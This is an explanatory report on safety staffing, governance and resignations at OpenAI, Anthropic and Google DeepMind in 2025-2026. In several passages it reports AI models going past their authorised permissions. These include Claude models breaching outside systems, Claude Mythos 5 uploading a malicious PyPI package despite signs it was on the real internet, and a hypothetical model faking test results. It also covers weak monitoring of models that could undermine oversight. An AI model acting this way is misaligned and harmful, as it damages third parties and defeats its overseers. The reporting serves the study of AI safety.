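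OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, three weeks before announcing it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and Radar Digital both describe a general resumption for the company's most advanced models. It remains unclear whether this includes the largest planned run, which OpenAI had put on hold in August. That run could presumably go ahead if it met the new conditions, but a general announcement does not establish that it did. Astra's release does not establish this either, because OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run so far, whereas the run on hold had not yet been carried out.

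### Robinson's resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The company was used to fixing problems as they appeared, and Robinson thought this habit would fail once AI agents could act by themselves. A week later, Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

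Robinson wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with enough overlapping protections that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Three barriers that each fail independently once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million. But if one bad setting can disable two of them at once, the odds are closer to one in 10,000. On 20 September the network block and the automatic stop both failed, leaving only the alarm and the people who answered it. For redundancy to work, engineers therefore have to look for weaknesses the barriers share, which is slow and hard to fit between launches.

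Power plants and airports also have an advantage over AI labs because engineers understand quite well how reactors and aircraft fail. Robinson seems to accept this, since he also calls for a new science of keeping dangerous AI agents under control and argues that new rules and laws would not be enough. A lab that followed this advice would have to slow down before it knew exactly which protections it needed. That is a lot to ask of one company with rivals, although Robinson criticised the industry as well as OpenAI.

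OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The events of the previous two months support that claim, but the reply does not address the complaint about pace. Robinson's job involved documenting each model just as the company was trying to ship it, so Robinson was well placed to see hurried work at that stage but may have seen less of any careful work done earlier. The criticism still deserves some weight because Robinson published it after OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled a model.

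On 9 October, within a week of the essay, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

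The three researchers disagreed in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

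Both sides seem to agree that the researchers shared information with people outside the company, but they disagree about whether the researchers had permission and why OpenAI reacted so severely. A company can have good reasons to punish even a well-meaning leaker, since details of its security could help an attacker. It could also use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of awkward staff. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

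The dismissals may affect others regardless of who was right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that a misjudgement can get them dismissed, and may share less than the rules allow. Evaluators such as METR rely on such employees to explain the company's records. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI began doing so the following month, in a pilot that included METR.

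### Putting safety staff inside research

The July merger revived the argument that OpenAI's critics and defenders had when the company closed its Superalignment team. The case for putting safety researchers inside the research division is that they can influence a model while it is still easy to change. Suppose a model learns during training to fake its test results because the automated grader never checks how it got them. A safety researcher who works with the training team may notice this in the second week and help fix the grader, while a separate team that receives the model near the end may not find the fault until the tenth week, when correcting it means repeating most of the training.

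In 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment researchers from their colleagues might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The Next Web described another risk, that people file warnings with a central risk team and nobody acts on them. The people writing the assessments may also know less about the model than the engineers who built it.

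However, a safety researcher inside the research division works for someone whose success depends on new models. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so when the two conflict, one executive may settle the argument before anyone else hears about it. With a separate team, senior leaders are more likely to hear about the disagreement before it is settled. Critics cited by The Next Web say safety staff inside research have less leverage to delay or block a product. Safety staff have no veto at OpenAI under either arrangement, so the structure mainly affects whether anyone is willing to recommend a delay and how strongly the evidence for it is worded when it reaches the chief executive.

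A made-up example shows how these effects can offset each other. Imagine 100 models, each with a serious fault.

| | Safety staff inside research | Separate safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed during training | 60 | 20 |
| Faulty models left before launch | 40 | 80 |
| Share of those that staff get stopped | 25% | 60% |
| Models released with the fault | 30 | 32 |

The integrated staff do slightly better here, despite being much worse at stopping launches. If they stopped only 10% of the faulty models instead of 25%, OpenAI would release 36 faulty models and the separate team would be the better choice. If *e* is the share of faults fixed early and *s* is the share of the remaining faulty models stopped before launch, the share released is (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*). Chen and the critics can both be correct, because his argument concerns *e* and theirs concerns *s*. The table also treats all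 faults alike. Integration would look worse if the faults hardest to fix during training were also the most dangerous, because stopping the launch would then be the only protection against them.

Some evidence suggests that safety work has influenced OpenAI's models during development. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a problem that had just caused harm. But OpenAI designed the test itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. Astra was also nearly finished when the merger took place, so much of the credit may belong to people working under the old structure.

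OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that integrated staff, or someone else at the company, can still stop a launch. But it is only one case, and it happened while OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after two security failures. A better test would be whether OpenAI would cancel a model it had already promised to customers, with a rival about to release something similar and no recent scandal.

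OpenAI could settle much of this by keeping a simple history of each model and letting outsiders inspect it. The history would need to record when safety staff first raised a problem, what the training team changed as a result, whether anyone recommended a delay and what the leaders decided. The assessors now working on site could compare models from before and after July 2026, allowing for the new security rules that arrived at about the same time. The number of recommended delays would not be enough by itself, because it should fall if integration is working but also if safety staff have become reluctant to object. If integration is working, serious faults discovered after release should become rarer too. If recommendations to delay nearly stop while customers and outside testers keep finding serious faults, the loss of independence is probably the stronger effect.

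## Anthropic: resignations at a company founded over safety concerns

Critics can blame much of what happened at OpenAI on Altman and a board that failed to control him, but that explanation fits Anthropic less well. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, partly because they were worried about safety, and they gave it a legal form and a board meant to keep commercial pressure away from safety decisions. Anthropic still withdrew a promise to stop training under certain conditions in February 2026, and two of its researchers resigned publicly that year with warnings about where AI was heading. Neither said that Anthropic had deprived its safety teams of resources, which is the main way their complaints differ from those of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers.

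### Anthropic's legal form and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That purpose, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This leaves the directors a lot of discretion. They could approve a hurried launch in good faith if they believed the revenue would pay for safety research, or a worse company would otherwise take the lead.

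The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a less usual part of Anthropic's governance. Its main power is to elect a majority of the directors. The trustees could replace a board that neglected safety, but they would first have to learn of the neglect, and outsiders can easily miss a shortage of chips in one research team.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that a public offering would probably force Anthropic either to put shareholders ahead of its mission or to adopt a share structure that kept the founders in control. Anthropic adopted such a structure, and its *Announcements* still described the company as a public benefit corporation when it began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November 2026.

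Outside investors therefore can't easily outvote the founders, but this protects safety work only from investors. Customers can still leave for a better model, and the founders may want to stay ahead too. SAN also expected analysts to call Anthropic slow and too safe whenever OpenAI released something more powerful. Founders who control the votes can ignore that criticism unless they need to raise more money soon.

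### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quoted it at length. He listed the work he was proud of, including research on why chatbots flatter their users and defences Anthropic had put into use against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also written one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*, he wrote that he had achieved everything he had hoped to at the company.

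Sharma's team does not seem to have lacked resources. He described projects that it had finished and, in one case, put into a product, whereas the Superalignment researchers at OpenAI said a lack of compute had blocked their more ambitious ideas.

In a few sentences of criticism, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in broader society, and also within the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Since he accused himself and society of the same failing, it is hard to tell how much of the complaint was about Anthropic in particular.

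In the passages Gizmodo quoted, Sharma did not explain what the pressures were, who applied them or what Anthropic had set aside, and he named no premature launch or shortened test. His most quoted line, "The world is in peril", referred to interconnected crises of which AI was only one, and a footnote cited a book about a "meta-crisis". He hoped to explore a poetry degree. Gizmodo called all this "vagueposting". Anthropic did not reply to Gizmodo.

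Some press coverage made the letter more specific than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that, according to Sharma, the safety team constantly faced these pressures, but in the sentence Gizmodo quoted, "we" refers to the people in the organisation. Sharma's complaint would be close to Leike's if managers had been pressing the safety team to approve products, but much more ordinary if everyone at a fast-growing company found it hard to live up to their ideals.

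The letter may be vague because Sharma knew of particular incidents but left them out to protect confidential details of products or security. Or he may have had no particular incident in mind and been describing how the work felt. He was well placed to know whether Anthropic had weakened a safeguard to meet a launch date, so a specific allegation from him would have been strong evidence of product pressure, but the letter makes none and is therefore weak evidence of it.

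### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September 2026, was much clearer about his objections. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on major projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He had been there for four months when he resigned. His job was to make models more capable, so Anthropic did not lose a safety researcher when he left. He probably knew little about the safety teams' budgets, but he would have known more about how hard the company was pushing its next model.

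The researcher wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By self-improving he meant AI that does the research needed to build its own, more capable successors. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

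The comparison is valuable because few people have done the same job at both companies. A board could address the problem he saw at OpenAI by hiring leaders who took the danger more seriously, but that would not fix the problem he saw at Anthropic. People who think AI could kill everyone, and that they are the most careful people building it, have a strong reason to build it first, so their good intentions could speed up the race.

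Coxon was more measured in interviews. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. If he is right, part of the pressure on Anthropic comes from overestimating its rivals. That would complicate the competition explanation, since a company might cut corners to beat a competitor that is further behind than the company believes.

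Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, reported that Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners on safety. This seems to contradict his post, but a company could test its models more carefully than anyone else and still, in his view, be irresponsible for trying to build self-improving AI at all. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made a similar distinction, reporting that Coxon thought the safety work at both labs was inadequate to the pressure around it but did not call it fake.

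Money is an unlikely motive. Anthropic employees' equity vests only after six months, and Coxon left after four. He kept his equity in OpenAI, the company he criticised more harshly. He did benefit from the attention, since he told WIRED he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing body. His financial choices make his forecast harder to dismiss as self-interest, though no more accurate.

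Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 100 million views of Coxon's post, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributed the difference largely to timing, since Coxon posted during a public backlash against data centres, and warned that a large audience does not make a claim more credible.

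### Hubinger, Marks and the company's reply

Coxon's warning got more support from his former colleagues than from its audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reported that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

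The 10% is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, so it is weak evidence. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because he runs the research meant to produce it and had little to gain by admitting this shortly before his employer sold shares. He did not blame a shortage of people or chips.

Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers carry on despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that current methods can nudge models towards better behaviour, but nothing can robustly align them. He wrote that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. OpenAI's Superalignment team,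 since disbanded, had a similar plan in 2023.

Marks came closest among Anthropic's critics and their sympathisers to describing product pressure, since he named commercial incentives directly. But he was writing about AI developers in general and gave no example of Anthropic putting a product ahead of a safety concern. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely, and that this was the purpose of the July 2026 staff letter he had signed. He stayed at Anthropic because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

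A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reported. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relayed a New York Times report on an internal group chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". These two or three supportive messages show that Coxon was not an isolated newcomer who had misread the company after four months, but they cannot show what most of the staff thought, since colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet.

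Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) reported that by 10 September the company was defending its record and promoting its safeguards. A spokesperson said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

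Coxon was worried about future models and had not called the current ones unsafe. Safeguards on current products therefore do not address his concern, but another part of the reply does. According to Gonzales, Anthropic has argued that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate the development and release of more powerful models. This is close to Coxon's proposal that Anthropic and OpenAI begin by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself. Anthropic and Coxon disagree about what to do until such rules exist, and he decided he could no longer help the company keep building in the meantime.

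The company had also recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Seven months earlier, Anthropic had changed the rule that would have required it to do so.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as the removal of a core safety commitment. According to AI CERTs, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that the reason was that pausing alone would not help anyone. The company gave a similar reason in the new policy.

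Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with public safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and a requirement that the board and the trust approve any decision that relies heavily on the risks from other developers. These give outsiders more information, but the old rule was easier to enforce because anyone could see whether the company had paused. The new duties mostly govern what the company publishes and who must approve its decisions.

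The promise cost Anthropic little when the company first made it in 2023, because its models were far from the danger it described. By February 2026, AI CERTs reported, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $14 billion, which suggested tenfold growth in a year. At that rate, revenue would grow about 1.8 times in three months, to about $25 billion. As a rough illustration, a three-month pause that stopped growth completely would have kept it at $14 billion. A real pause might have cost less if customers had kept using the existing models, or more if they had left for a rival and not come back.

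Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company considered alone. If two rivals are equally advanced, the world will probably get the dangerous capability at about the same time whether or not Anthropic pauses. But every other lab can truthfully make the same argument, so none of them stops, even if all would prefer to. Anthropic had tried to break this pattern by binding itself in advance, but it gave up the commitment when keeping it had become a disadvantage.

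Money alone may not explain the decision, because in the same month the company gave up business over a different principle. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February, effectively blacklisting it. According to SAN, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to remove safeguards from its model. Anthropic sued but failed to stop the blacklisting. Losing military customers is costly but, unlike a pause, does not stop a company from training its next model. Anthropic may be willing to give up revenue for its principles but not its position at the frontier, as one would expect if it believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

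Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic halted some training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was slowing down at about the same time, so Anthropic had less risk of falling behind than if it had stopped alone.

### Safety staff and research

Besides the safety groups under Hubinger and Marks and the one Sharma led, Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, headed by Logan Graham, that tests models for dangerous abilities. Dave Orr, a former director of engineering at Google DeepMind, heads the Safeguards team, according to the software blogger Willison. Reliable headcounts are hard to find, so it is unclear how fast these teams have grown or what share of the company's staff they make up.

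Some of OpenAI's best-known alignment researchers moved to Anthropic. Leike resigned from OpenAI over its priorities in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar research. Schulman followed in August but stayed only briefly. Leike's choice suggests he expected better support at Anthropic, though it doesn't show whether he got it. Scandinaro moved the other way in February 2026, leaving to run OpenAI's Preparedness team in the same month that Sharma resigned. For a company with few senior safety specialists, two such losses in a month would matter more than a change in total headcount.

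Anthropic's growth makes it especially hard to judge what share of its revenue goes to safety. SAN put the company's annualised revenue at $47 billion in mid-2026, up from $10 billion the year before. Safety spending would have had to grow 4.7-fold to keep the same share. SAN also reported that Anthropic spent almost all its revenue on research and development, but that category includes both pretraining and safety research, so readers can infer little about the balance between them.

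The published work is easier to assess. Anthropic has put defences against bioterrorism into its products and does research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company revealed that Claude, its AI model, had completed a safety research experiment with minimal human input. If AI systems take over more of this work, compute will become a better measure of safety investment than headcount, because a small team could direct thousands of experiments if it had enough chips to run them.

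Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gave the company a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, Gonzales reported. Both companies received a D+ for existential safety. The grades cover policies, governance and disclosure, so they are a poor guide to how many researchers or chips a safety team has.

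### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said there was a low chance of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The Rundown AI noted that the company based this partly on its models being unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly. METR reviewed the assessment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

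METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that the company withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because METR had access to internal material and still agreed with the company's overall conclusion.

The source of the low risk matters because capabilities grow. As an illustration, suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: the model has harmful aims (a 20% chance), it is capable enough to act on them (1%), and the safeguards fail to stop it (50%). The risk is

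0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 20. To bring it back to 1 in 1,000, alignment and safeguards together would have to be 50 times better. These numbers are invented, and the three chances are not really independent, since a more capable model would also be better at defeating safeguards. But the example shows why a safety team that is adequate for this year's models can be far too weak for next year's.

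Anthropic's security incidents support METR's doubts about monitoring. According to Gonzales, in four cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the open internet. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic only found it in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases of similar or greater severity.

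In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first said that its models appeared to think the systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew this claim as too strong on 9 September, after finding that the models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and had continued despite the possibility of harm. When researchers reran the PyPI case and told the model plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet, the model never repeated the original attack, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

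With more money, Anthropic could probably have discovered the incidents sooner. It was able to search its transcripts, and did so thoroughly once it had found the fourth case, so a larger monitoring team might have caught the January incident months earlier. It is less clear that more money would produce a reliable method for aligning much more capable models, because that may require new ideas, and it is hard to predict when researchers will have them.

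### Too few resources or too fast a race

A simple way to sort the criticisms is to ask whether giving Anthropic's safety teams more people and chips would answer them.

| Source | Main concern | Would more safety staff and compute answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Unspecified pressure to set values aside | Unclear |
| Coxon | A race to build self-improving AI | No |
| Hubinger | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Partly |
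| Marks | Commercial incentives, a race and no robust alignment method | Partly, but many staff also want more time |
| METR | Weak evidence and monitoring behind the low-risk finding | Largely |
| MisAnthropic Statement | Anthropic builds what it warns about | No |

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement that a coalition of public figures signed in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's share offering. The signatories complain that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Much more spending on safety would presumably not satisfy them, or Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who in October urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs altogether.

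Anthropic answers that meaningful safety research requires access to the most advanced models, The Rundown AI reported. This argument has some force, because researchers cannot study how a model deceives its overseers until a model can do so. It justifies having such models to study, but not necessarily being first to build them or selling them to millions of people. Those steps need a separate argument, either that the revenue pays for the research or that a less careful developer would otherwise lead.

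The two kinds of complaint overlap because a race leaves less time for safety research, and extra staff can make up for only some of the lost time. A slower race would therefore help a team of any size. Suppose that making a new generation of models safe takes 24 months of research, and that researchers can divide half of the work among themselves but must do the rest in sequence. Doubling the staff cuts the total to 18 months and quadrupling it to 15, but no amount of hiring can cut it below 12. If the race produces those models in ten months, even an unlimited safety budget will not be enough.

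This may explain how Anthropic's safety researchers could have had better support than OpenAI's Superalignment team and still been so worried. But the absence of complaints about resources does not prove that they had enough. Of the two people who resigned, Sharma was too vague to rule out a shortage, and Coxon never worked on a safety team. Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company when they wrote, and might have taken a dispute over chips to their managers before posting about it on X.

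## Google DeepMind: safety staffing, publication and late reports

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funds it from its own profits, so the lab does not have to find investors to pay its safety researchers. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue. If labs neglect safety mainly because they are short of money, DeepMind should neglect it less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

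Google still faces competitive pressure despite its wealth. It declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. By August 2026, its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks to catch up, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

### How fast the safety team grew

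DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team is its main group working on technical ways to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. In an August 2024 summary of the team's work, Google DeepMind reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. A team member, replying to a reader, put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries, excluding those who worked on the safety of current products.

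The best comparison for the whole lab comes from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's estimate that DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. If the safety team's two growth figures cover January 2023 to August 2024, the team grew by about 90% in that period, while research and engineering staff would have grown by about 47% at Zeki's rate. The safety team's share of that staff would then have risen by more than a quarter. This result is rough because Zeki's rate is an average over several years, but the safety team was probably growing faster than the lab as a whole.

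DeepMind does not seem to have published a growth rate for the team since. To keep its share of a company growing 27% a year, the team would have needed roughly 50 to 80 people by August 2026. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, in December 2025 that it was hiring "quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI". That doesn't necessarily mean its share was falling. Zeki put headcount growth at 97% a year for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, so a safety team at either company would have to hire much faster than DeepMind's to keep the same share of staff.

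The team's size has also become a less informative measure of Google's total safety effort. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team's leaders wrote that work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, used to happen largely inside their team but was now spread across "a huge number of teams across Google" (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Google's security staff, for example, help build the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. The total effort may therefore have grown much more than the team has, although counting people who spend only a tenth of their week on safety can overstate it.

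### What money does not buy

Shah's account of DeepMind suggests that a safety team with enough money can still struggle to get its work into the product. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to make it safer can make it worse at any of the others, and checking for that takes time. Shah therefore thinks outsiders should see AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. He believes they care about safety but can make only a few changes for it at a time.

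The team used to avoid working on Gemini's current problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar wrote that it now works closely with the Gemini teams to get safety methods into the product. They argue that today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over, and that there may not be much time left. Those are good reasons, but the change leaves fewer people to work on problems that no current model has. The team says it will keep investing in research on aligning very powerful systems.

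Like the testers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Shah's team has no veto. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wants to launch a model that the team considers unsafe, his decision stands. Shah dislikes the question of who would prevail, because it assumes that safety staff and the company are adversaries. He sees the job as giving decision-makers the right information. He would take an objection to his manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against the launch. Dragan started as head of safety and now also co-leads post-training for Gemini, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This gives her more influence than a separate head of safety might have, but it also means she helps build the models whose launch she may need to oppose.

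### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

In its 2024 summary, the safety team took pride in "currently setting the bar on transparency around evaluations". Seven months later, on 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's term for a system card.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as an "experimental" model | – |
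| 16 April | First model card | 22 days |
| 28 April | Results of dangerous-capability tests | 34 days |
| 9 May | Card updated for a newer version of the model | 45 days |
| Late June | Longer technical report | About three months |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was short. In its automated tests of everyday safety, the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than an older Gemini. It named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the work done before release but gave no results, and promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the document "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished testing (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report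 of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after its release*).

Critics said Google had broken three sets of promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art, including dangerous-capability tests where it was responsible to disclose them.
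- Under a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023, it undertook to report its systems' capabilities and limitations publicly.
- In Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which repeated much of this and added a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks, "if at all".

Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as beating rivals by "meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too minor for its promises to apply. Its better defence is that the promises, as quoted, set no deadline, so a report published a month later could still satisfy them. But a safety report is most useful to customers and governments when they are deciding whether to trust a model, and the public had been using this one for nearly five weeks by the time the dangerous-capability results came out. *Google breaks its promises*,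 an article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

Google first explained the missing model card by saying that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who headed the Gemini product, said on 3 April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for full release. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, saying that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap". Such a wide release makes the experimental label hard to accept as a reason for delaying the card. The "asap" statement is also one of the few places in this episode where Google itself linked the release to speed.

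Sixty UK lawmakers accused DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published through the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August 2025. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute.

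That reply left out when the institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told TIME that it had given access only after releasing the model. In April, Google did not answer reporters who asked whether government testers had seen the model, and its update later that month mentioned outside testers without naming them. The Seoul wording would have let Google say that no government had tested the model before launch. The critics have a stronger case here than on the missing deadline, because for five months Google did not explain the institute's role.

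PauseAI's UK director said that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby in London, and that other companies had done similar things. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February. Competition would explain why two rivals were late by the same amount within two months of each other, but two cases could easily be a coincidence.

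### Testing at intervals

Google also had a technical argument for releasing the model when it did. For each serious risk, its framework defines a critical capability level, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and a lower alert threshold. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore tests at regular intervals, and after unusually large jumps in ability, instead of before every release.

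In the updated card, Google wrote that tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The results for 2.5 Pro confirmed this, though not always by a comfortable margin. On simulated hacking tasks, the model solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. When a newer version came out in May, Google repeated some of the cyber tests on it.

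Shah prefers tests at fixed intervals because they can take as long as they need. Companies want launch schedules to be as short as possible, he argues, so requiring tests before launch rewards testers for making them fast. OpenAI's week of tests for GPT-4o is an example. Shah makes an exception for a model's willingness to misbehave, which can change a lot from one version to the next. Before any launch, his team's colleagues test whether a model will do things like help with suicide notes, and he said Google would not launch a model that did badly enough.

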